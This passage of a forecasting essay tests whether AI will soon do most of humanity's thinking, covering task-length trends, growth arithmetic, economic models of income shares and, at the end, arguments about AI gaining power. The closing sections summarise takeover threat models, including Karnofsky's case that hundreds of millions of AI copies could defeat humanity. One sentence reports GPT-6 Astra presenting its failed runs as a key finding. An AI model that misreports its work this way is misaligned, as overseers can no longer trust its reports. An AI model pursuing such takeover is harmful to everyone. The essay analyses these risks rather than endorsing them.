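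None of these rates measures how much better models are getting at thinking. METR's measure of task length comes closer. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that pace, they would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, in the autumn of 2028.

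*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at tenfold annual growth that error shifts the date by only about four months. An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that in 2026 or 2027 growth would fall back from tenfold a year, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable part of computing budgets. METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet.

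As AI becomes able to complete longer tasks, it becomes useful for more kinds of work, but this doesn't increase the amount of AI thinking. The gains are also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models by rewarding success.

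### When AI would match humanity, and when humans would fall below 1%

Let g be the factor by which AI thinking grows each year relative to human thinking. After t years, A has grown to A × gᵗ. Setting that equal to H gives the time until AI matches humanity:

t = ln(H / A) / ln(g).

For the human share to fall from one half to 1%, AI must then grow 99-fold, which takes

ln(99) / ln(g)

more years. The table applies both formulas to the starting values from the different units, at growth rates of 25, 5 and 2.5. The first is the original projection, the second is close to the growth in agent capacity, and the third is growth in chips alone.

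| Starting point | H / A | 25-fold | 5-fold | 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read and written, early 2026 | 9 | late 2026 | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |
| Operations, end of 2025, brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 82 | mid-2027 | late 2028 | late 2030 |
| Operations, end of 2025, brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 8,200 | late 2028 | mid-2031 | late 2035 |
| Working hours, end of 2027, 720 million AI jobs | 5 | mid-2028 | end of 2028 | late 2029 |
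| Working hours, end of 2027, 140 million AI jobs | 26 | end of 2028 | end of 2029 | mid-2031 |
| Working hours, end of 2027, 28 million AI jobs | 129 | mid-2029 | early 2031 | spring 2033 |
| Extra time until the human share is 1% | | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |

Better software does not increase the number of operations that chips perform, so a strict count of operations belongs in the table's last column. The table leaves out AI's power use, which grows more slowly than operations because each generation of chips does more per watt. If it doubled every year from 25 gigawatts in early 2026, it would match the power use of human brains in late 2028. Token traffic has been growing about tenfold a year, according to figures Epoch AI collected from Google and Exponential View. At that rate AI would pass humanity in early 2027, though most of the tokens would be ones it reads rather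 than writes.

The estimate of the brain's computing power has the largest effect on when AI matches humanity. Using Carlsmith's high figure instead of his low one delays that date by ten years if AI capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, but by less than three if it grows 25-fold. The growth rate usually matters more for when humans fall below 1% of the total. With 140 million AI jobs at the end of 2027, that would happen in spring 2030 at 25-fold growth and in mid-2036 at 2.5-fold growth. Starting with 720 million jobs would bring the date forward by only half a year at the faster rate and just under two years at the slower one.

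The value of an AI working hour affects the dates in the same way as the starting number. If each hour were worth a tenth of a human hour, the dates would be about nine months later at 25-fold annual growth and about two and a half years later at 2.5-fold. The formula gives no date for work that AI cannot do at all.

Musk's date for AI passing the sum of human intelligence, around 2031, is later than most of the dates in the table, so it is unsurprising as arithmetic. But the arithmetic supports it only if AI systems learn to do most of what people do by then and AI capacity keeps growing this fast for several more years.

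### Whether AI could speed up its own growth

AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. If AI took over the research entirely, it could create a software feedback loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms, which yield better AI, and so on, without any more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that for this loop to sustain rapid progress, doubling the research input must at least double the software's performance, over many doublings.

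We can write the condition as r ≥ 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. In a simple model, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the previous one. If r is 1.3, each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, so progress slows after an initial burst. If r is exactly 1, each takes the same time.

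MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates of r from several areas of software, which are generally above 1, and they think an accelerating loop is about as likely as not. They also see a lot of room for improvement, since by one very rough measure language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. If the loop occurs, they project that AI research effort would grow at least 50-fold a year over the decade.

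Measuring r is hard because AI companies have been adding researchers and computing power at the same time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast algorithms improve, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. If efficiency tripled while research effort doubled, r would be ln(3) / ln(2) ≈ 1.6, well over what a loop needs. But over the same years the computing used to train leading language models grew about fivefold a year, and researchers presumably had far more of it for experiments too. If half the improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from the extra computing, r for the research effort alone would be 0.8, and a loop on a fixed stock of chips would slow down.

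Millions of AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but too little computing power to test them, a problem known as the compute bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models of research to data from four AI companies. In the first, researchers could easily replace computing power. In the second, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, extra researchers achieved little without extra computing power. The same data can therefore support either conclusion. On the need for experiments in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a huge research workforce would design them far better, reuse old data and replace some of them with simulations. These measures would help, but nobody knows how much they would help AI research, where a technique that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large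 one.

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) raises broader objections. It argues that the idea of machines rapidly improving themselves far beyond human intelligence depends on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the historical doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. The slowest step in a process also tends to limit its overall speed, and physical resources run out. Thorstad also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to the quantities that have grown exponentially. In areas such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

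The point about ideas is a reason to expect a lower r, but it doesn't settle whether r is below 1, since the estimates of r already include ideas getting harder to find. His last objection is the most serious for anyone who expects machines of Good's kind. It matters less for a forecast of the human share, which concerns the amount of thinking. That share falls from one half to 1% after only 6.6 doublings of AI thinking, so a loop that ran out after ten doublings would still push it below 1%, even if it fell short of the intelligence explosion some people expect. The forecast also doesn't depend on a loop, since every date in the table assumes steady growth.

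The most direct evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic. METR concluded in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The report adds that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. A doubled pace would be a large effect, but a one-off boost could produce it even if r were well below 1. A feedback loop would produce a speed-up that kept growing.

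Spending on AI help is growing. Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth will have to slow soon. The figure also measures the input to research, not the output that the loop depends on.

### Limits from power, money, data and demand

If we measure intelligence by the power it uses, the human share will not fall to 1% in the foreseeable future. Human brains together use about 165 gigawatts, so AI would need more than 16,000. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. AI currently draws some tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares with the consumption of New York state.

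Counting working hours makes the target much easier to reach. To leave humans with 1% of those hours, AI would have to do 356 billion jobs, which would take about 85 billion agents running day and night. At 16 watts each, the best figure in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, the agents would draw about 1,400 gigawatts before cooling and other overheads, or two fifths of the world's electricity. If software became ten times more efficient, they would need 140 gigawatts, which is several times what AI uses now but less than all human brains use.

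Money may run short before electricity does. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it each year, spending has to grow by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7 a year. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Humanity's share would take about five years to fall from one half to 1% through growth in computing power alone. Five years of spending growth at that rate would bring the total to about $13 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the world's present economic output. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings.

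MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case is much cheaper. If inference computing only doubles each year and algorithms supply the rest of the fivefold growth, spending grows by about a third a year. It would reach roughly $2.3 trillion after 2.9 years, when the human share in this case would have fallen from one half to 1%. Whether the human share falls below 1% within the next decade therefore depends mainly on continued software progress, unless AI revenue can pay for vastly more chips. Automated factories could also make chips cheaper, but they would take time to build.

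In the short run, AI capacity growth is limited by how fast data centres can be built. Epoch AI finds that a data centre drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Much of the capacity that could exist by then is therefore already under construction or on order.

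A shortage of training data would limit AI's abilities more than the number of copies running. A company that has run out of useful text can still run as many copies of its existing model as it has chips for, but its models would improve more slowly at tasks they can't yet do. MacAskill and Moorhouse list scarce data among the possible limits on training runs, and noted in 2025 that the returns to training on more text already seemed to be diminishing. Companies had turned to reinforcement learning instead. It works best where a computer can check the answers, which may be why models are still so much better at coding than at judging arguments.

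Demand has not limited the growth of AI capacity so far. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world wanted between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second at current prices, and that demand was growing about tenfold a year. Capacity to supply tokens from a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold a year. At these rates, even if supply started at 20 billion tokens a second, the top of Epoch AI's range, and demand started at 4 billion, demand would overtake supply in a year and a half. For requests with very long background material, which are typical of agents, the chips could supply only 500 million tokens a second, so demand may already have exceeded supply.

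It is less clear that anyone will want 99 times as much thinking as humanity does. People might find endless uses for cheap AI, such as checking every contract or testing every possible drug, but many of the later uses would be worth less than the first ones. Companies will not build the chips unless customers pay for them.

### The record of the forecasters

Musk has made this kind of forecast before. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", and smarter than all humans within five years (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). The first forecast was wrong if it meant all-round ability. At the end of 2025 the best model METR had measured succeeded at about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours, and in late 2026 the leading models still could not do Epoch AI's work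 to the standard it expects of employees. The second forecast pointed to 2029, but in July 2026 he again put that point about five years away, in 2031. His date slipped by two years in a little over two years, although he may not have meant exactly the same thing each time.

Most other people have instead underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who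 was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

MacAskill and Moorhouse were also too cautious about the length of tasks AI can complete. When they wrote, that length was doubling every seven months, and they thought AI might be able to automate many month-long tasks in three to six years. At METR's current rate, models would complete half of such tasks by autumn 2027, two and a half years after the forecast.

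Forecasters who have underestimated AI progress can overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to her original forecast, although the two are not strictly comparable because METR's figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

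Todd's results are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses fast growth as hype. They are weaker evidence for Musk's forecast, because the questions concerned benchmarks and revenue over 18 months, and Musk belongs to the one group that was too optimistic. A trend can beat expectations for that long and still end before 2031 because money or useful work runs out.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, now forecasts powerful AI much sooner than before. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence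 is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This one uncertain estimate moved the forecast by more than a year, and a slightly different estimate could move it back. If they are right, AI would begin to supply the kinds of thinking it now lacks as the chips shipped through 2027 come into use, making the earlier dates in the table much more likely.

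## Whether a small share of the thinking means a small share of the economy

AI's share of the world's thinking is already much larger than its share of the world's income. By early 2026 it handled about a tenth of all tokens, counting those it reads. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year in July, less than 0.1% of world output. Other companies also sell AI, and customers often gain more from it than they pay, but neither is likely to close a hundredfold gap.

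The gap exists because income depends on what one more hour of thinking is worth, which can fall as the number of hours grows. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Trammell and Patel, the podcaster who questioned Musk, illustrates this with a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each new oasis lowers the price of water, and if the owners dig enough, they end up with far more water but less income. Whether AI thinking becomes as cheap as that water depends on how easily it can replace human thinking.

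### The human share of income

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aHʳ + (1 − a)Aʳ]^(1/r).

Y is the economy's output, and H and A are human and AI thinking, as before. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much human thinking counts relative to AI thinking. The exponent r, which is at most 1 and unrelated to the r of the software feedback loop, sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and the relative price of AI thinking falls by 1%, buyers use about 2% more of it relative to human thinking.

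In a competitive market, an hour of human thinking earns what one more hour would add to output. Differentiating Y with respect to H gives

∂Y/∂H = aHʳ⁻¹Y¹⁻ʳ.

Multiplying by H gives total human pay, and dividing that by Y gives the human share of income:

aHʳ / [aHʳ + (1 − a)Aʳ].

If a is 0.5, this simplifies to 1 / [1 + (A/H)ʳ]. When r is 1, that equals H / (H + A), the human share of total intelligence. When r is below 1 and AI does most of the thinking, people's share of income is larger than their share of the thinking.

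The table compares an economy in which AI and people do equal amounts of thinking with one in which AI does a million times as much as people, the case Musk considered on Cheeky Pint. In both, a is 0.5.

| r | Elasticity | Human share of income | Growth in output | Growth in human pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.0001% | 500,000-fold | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% | 250,000-fold | 500-fold |
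| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| −1 | 0.5 | almost 100% | 2-fold | 4-fold |

The same million-to-one ratio can therefore leave people with almost none of the income or almost all of it. But a larger share doesn't necessarily mean a higher income. When r is −1, people earn nearly everything because human thinking limits output, and a million times as much AI only doubles it. When r is 0.5, they earn a thousandth of the income but are 500 times richer than before.

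For past technology, r was probably well below zero. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate by Young that the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.4 to 0.5, which puts r between −1.5 and −1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which also found that capital was a poor substitute for labour in the United States. But all of these estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them. An elasticity measured on spreadsheets, which made accountants more useful, may not hold for software that does an accountant's whole job.

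Jones and Tonetti avoid this by dividing the economy into tasks. Within a task, a machine can replace a person completely once it is cheap enough, but one task can't easily replace another. The elasticity for the whole economy then changes as machines take over more tasks. Much of the disagreement among economists is about how many tasks AI will leave to people, and for how long.

### If AI can do every job

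*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute, and compute grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. As compute becomes plentiful, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, because an economy that left any of it entirely to a fixed number of people would stop growing.

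From then on, a worker is worth the compute that employing her saves. If the compute to replace an hour of her work rents for $5, no employer will pay her more than $5 an hour. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = p(Q + C),

where Q is the economy's compute, C is the compute it would take to do everything people do, and p is the output from one unit of compute. People together earn pC, so their share of income is

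C / (Q + C).

This is the human share of total intelligence, counted in computer operations. Each person's contribution is counted as the compute needed for the hardest task they can do. The formula gives an upper limit on people's share of income, because they earn less than this if they also do supplementary work. In Restrepo's long run, then, people who do 1% of the thinking by this measure earn at most 1% of the income from production.

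Workers' pay needn't fall, though. Output grows in step with compute while pay levels off, but Restrepo proves that total pay never drops below its level before AI. If it did, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages. Restrepo assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone's farms had to outbid data centres for land and electricity, its members could end up poorer than before.

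Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that fixed resources such as minerals can cause growth to stall and wages to collapse. In their most aggressive scenario, where AI can do all work within five years, the economy grows about ten times faster than usual, but wages still collapse as automation nears completion.

Restrepo's guarantee also covers only total pay. When compute is plentiful and better algorithms make a job automatable, pay for the skill it requires drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that replaces it. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and total pay rises throughout.

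We can be fairly sure that the economy is far from this long run, in which output would grow as fast as compute. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, while US business output grew 2.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Labour's share of income may also never fall to zero if some essential work remains too expensive to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that perception and movement, which people find effortless, can take far more computing than mathematics. If essential physical tasks need enough computing, people will keep doing them for a long time.

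*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will remain necessary for directing AI's work, checking it and taking legal responsibility for it. Unchecked AI work can look useful while being worthless or harmful, so adding more of it without more oversight damages the economy. In one small example, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a key finding in a report. But checking is also a kind of thinking, and if AI learns to do it reliably, Restrepo's model treats it as another task that requires a certain amount of compute.

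### If some tasks stay human

In January 1986, the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although its other parts were mostly sound. The economist Charles Jones uses the accident to illustrate "weak links", tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also quotes his observation that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

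Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If AI makes one task free and unlimited, and nobody changes jobs, output rises by a factor of 1 / 0.95, or about 5%. If AI does this for 19 of the 20, output rises 20-fold. In either case, the price of the unlimited tasks falls to zero, so all the income goes to the people doing the rest, even if they do a negligible share of the world's thinking.

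Real automation is less favourable to workers, because machines cost money and their owners collect the income from the tasks they take over. Automating a task lowers labour's share of income, but making an already automated task cheaper raises it by shifting spending towards work that people still do. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu showed in 2024 that these effects can balance, so labour's share can hold steady through a long period of automation.

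Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as automation in 2019. They found that bottlenecks could limit growth, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti have since used US data to estimate when this might happen. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They also estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 (beyond what extra workers and equipment explain) would not have happened.

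If AI continues this historical pattern, economic growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy starts automating as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060, so the model stops being usable some time before then. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects the large gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of them.

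These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their draft preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses automated each year, a step they describe as heroic. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. History favours the economists, since seventy years of rapid progress in computers left the rate of economic growth roughly unchanged. But no earlier machine could learn a new job from instructions and examples, so a projection from that record could badly underestimate how quickly AI will take over the tasks people still do.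 Until AI takes over those tasks, people could do 1% of the thinking and still earn half the income.

### Robots that build robots

Much of the work that AI can't do is physical. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "industrial explosion" for what might follow if robots could do this work, including staffing the factories that build more robots. A new factory today needs human workers, who can't be manufactured. With robot workers, the economy could keep expanding for as long as it had energy and materials.

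*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast AI could expand industry. Binder assumes that AI able to do all remote work could also operate robots, and that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost about as much as a car. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running day and night.

Binder calculates the growth rate from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment each one holds. A method developed by John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested its output. With no new technology, it could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

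The start would be slower, since hardly any robots exist yet. In Binder's simulations, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two more to double again. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Minerals matter less because mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its costs would do little harm. If one task in 20 still needed people, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers.

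The calculation assumes no research, so slow experiments don't affect it, but they would limit how far the economy could improve on the methods of 2017. For example, engineers can run harsher tests to learn sooner whether a turbine blade will last ten years, but they can't find out by thinking alone.

The tables are good evidence that materials and machinery wouldn't prevent rapid growth. They are weaker evidence that it would happen within a year or two, because they assume that all industries can expand together, even those where only a few companies have the necessary know-how. High-bandwidth memory, for example, is already limiting the supply of AI chips. Rapid growth also depends on AI that can do people's jobs. Binder says current systems are not close, and that his attempts to automate his own job failed. If AI could do those jobs, the physical tasks that protect labour's share would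 start to disappear, and the economy would move towards the one Restrepo describes.

For now, people are building the AI industry through ordinary investment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that US companies will complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, more than the 165 gigawatts that all human brains use. Investment over 2025–2032, including spending on projects that finish later, would total about $10.3 trillion. That averages 3.6% of US output a year, a larger share than canals, railways or highways took in their time. Access to power and suitable sites has become as important to the expansion as better chips and models.

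### What the 2026 data show

US workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began measuring it in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share at 66.2% in late 1960. Owners of businesses and property received about a third of the income then, even though people did nearly all the world's thinking.

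On a broader measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers are set to receive less than half of all US income in 2026, which has not happened in any other year since 1929. Productivity rose 2.4% over the latest year while hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation, so most of the gain did not go to workers. Non-financial corporations' profits per unit of output rose 18.7%.

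The decline in labour's share of US national income began too early for AI to have started it. The share stayed between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War and began falling in 2001, according to a speech by Barr of the Federal Reserve covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. AI may have added to the latest drop, a full percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds only small and mixed effects on the labour market so far.

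Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, close to the average since 1947 and up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects factors older than generative AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that the economist Gregory Daco agrees the gains so far predate AI.

Some of the pickup may not reflect better technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that excludes the effect of working staff and equipment harder. That measure rose only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while ordinary labour productivity rose about 2.5%.

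AI has so far affected output mainly through the building of data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts US spending on them and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. He estimates that the boom has raised GDP by only 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings his estimate to 0.6%. AI's effect on productivity is harder to find. In an interview for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expects productivity to grow by around 2.5% a year, rather than the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

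These numbers fit the weak-links view, but they hardly count against Restrepo, because both views predict modest effects while AI can do only part of most jobs. It would be more informative if labour's share kept falling quickly while AI took over entire occupations.

### Income from work and income from ownership

People also earn money from what they own, so labour's share is only part of the human share of income. If L is labour's share and f is the fraction of all other income that goes to people, the total human share is

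L + (1 − L)f.

At present f is 1, because AI systems own nothing. If it stays at 1, people will receive all the world's income even if they do almost none of the thinking and their work earns only 0.1% of that income.

Trammell and Patel expect this outcome to leave most people far behind. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated machines, workers to run them became scarcer, so wages rose and returns fell. But if machines can run themselves, that correction stops and capital's share of income, historically 20% to 40%, rises towards 100%.

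Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. The poorer half hold roughly half their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini for income could reach about 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and got the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

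Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that return 30% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half its return. After 38 years the second family holds less than 1% of their combined wealth, although its own fortune has grown about 200-fold. Trammell and Patel also expect trusts and foundations that commit to spending slowly to hold a growing share of wealth. If AI systems ran such a fund and no person had a claim on the money, f would begin to fall below 1.

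Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment for underused workers to operate. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so owning them would not make up for this. As a remedy, Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world. Coordination matters because investors can avoid one country's tax by putting new money elsewhere. This leaves the low-tax country with twice as much capital in about a decade if the return on capital is 5%, and in a year if it is 100%.

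Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, treats the fall of labour's share to zero and the need for a global capital tax as separate claims. The need for the tax doesn't follow from the fall alone, because a country that gave every citizen an equal stake in its data centres could have no wages and little inequality. Restrepo mentions a universal income and also an option similar to equal stakes, which is to treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns.

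The technology analyst Ben Thompson rejects the scenario itself, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He points out that people found new and valuable work after machines took over most farm labour. That precedent helps only if the new work is something AI can't do, as it was something tractors couldn't do, and this is what's in dispute. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that it's contradictory to suppose that AI does everything while property law stays the same. People would keep receiving all the income in Trammell and Patel's world only if the law kept protecting owners who contribute nothing to production, and no production function can show whether it would.

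## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Property rights last only as long as nobody who can overturn them chooses to. Musk's third premise implies that AI would be able to overturn them once it did most of the thinking. How plausible this is depends on what intelligence means. AI researchers often define it as the ability to achieve one's goals in many different settings. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) defines power almost the same way, as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever anyone else wants or does. Under these definitions, greater intelligence automatically brings greater power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) points out that Stalin would then have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. The premise is a claim about the world only if intelligence means something narrower, such as skill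 at understanding, problem-solving and planning.

### Gorillas, chimpanzees and a second species

A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but people decide how much forest gorillas have left. Shah, in *Can We Really Control AI?*, credits Russell with the term "gorilla problem" for the risk that humans will end up in the gorillas' position if they build machines more intelligent than themselves. Humans and gorillas diverged about ten million years ago and share almost 98% of their genes, according to Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*. Evidently, a small biological difference can accompany an enormous difference in power.

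Russell reasons that intelligence gives humans power over other species, so once people build machines of superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power forever over something more powerful than themselves. He treats intelligence as several abilities rather than a single quantity. A search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, while a chess program plans very well but has no memory, so he doesn't expect AI to pass humans at a single moment. His argument requires machines to be better than humans at whatever gives humans their power, however much of the world's thinking they do.

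In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) calls this the "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks.) According to the argument, intelligence gives humans control by letting them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. Humans would lose that control if they built AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs pursued large-scale goals, the goals conflicted with human ones, and all this allowed the AIs to take control of humanity's future. Ngo is most confident that AI will become much more intelligent than people and least confident that it will pursue large-scale goals of its own. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41% (0.8⁴).

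Ngo doesn't think superior intelligence alone would give AIs control. Whether they gained it would also depend on how fast they developed, how well people understood them, how tightly people constrained them and how well governments and companies cooperated. Carlsmith summarizes the argument in two lines: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that's scary. He concedes that this is far from airtight. The argument also assumes that the second species would be more powerful, which is the point in dispute.

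The history of apes helps separate the effect of ability from that of numbers. Genetic estimates put the long-run ancestral human population at the equivalent of only about 10,000 breeding adults. Our ancestors can hardly have overtaken other apes by outnumbering them, and they became numerous because they had already become powerful. This supports Russell and Ngo, but it counts somewhat against an argument that starts from humans' share of total intelligence.

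### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, makes the best case that numbers matter. He argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were a great many copies acting together, each able to do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever finishes training it can use the same chips to run an enormous number of copies.

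Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could run

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million

copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions of them.

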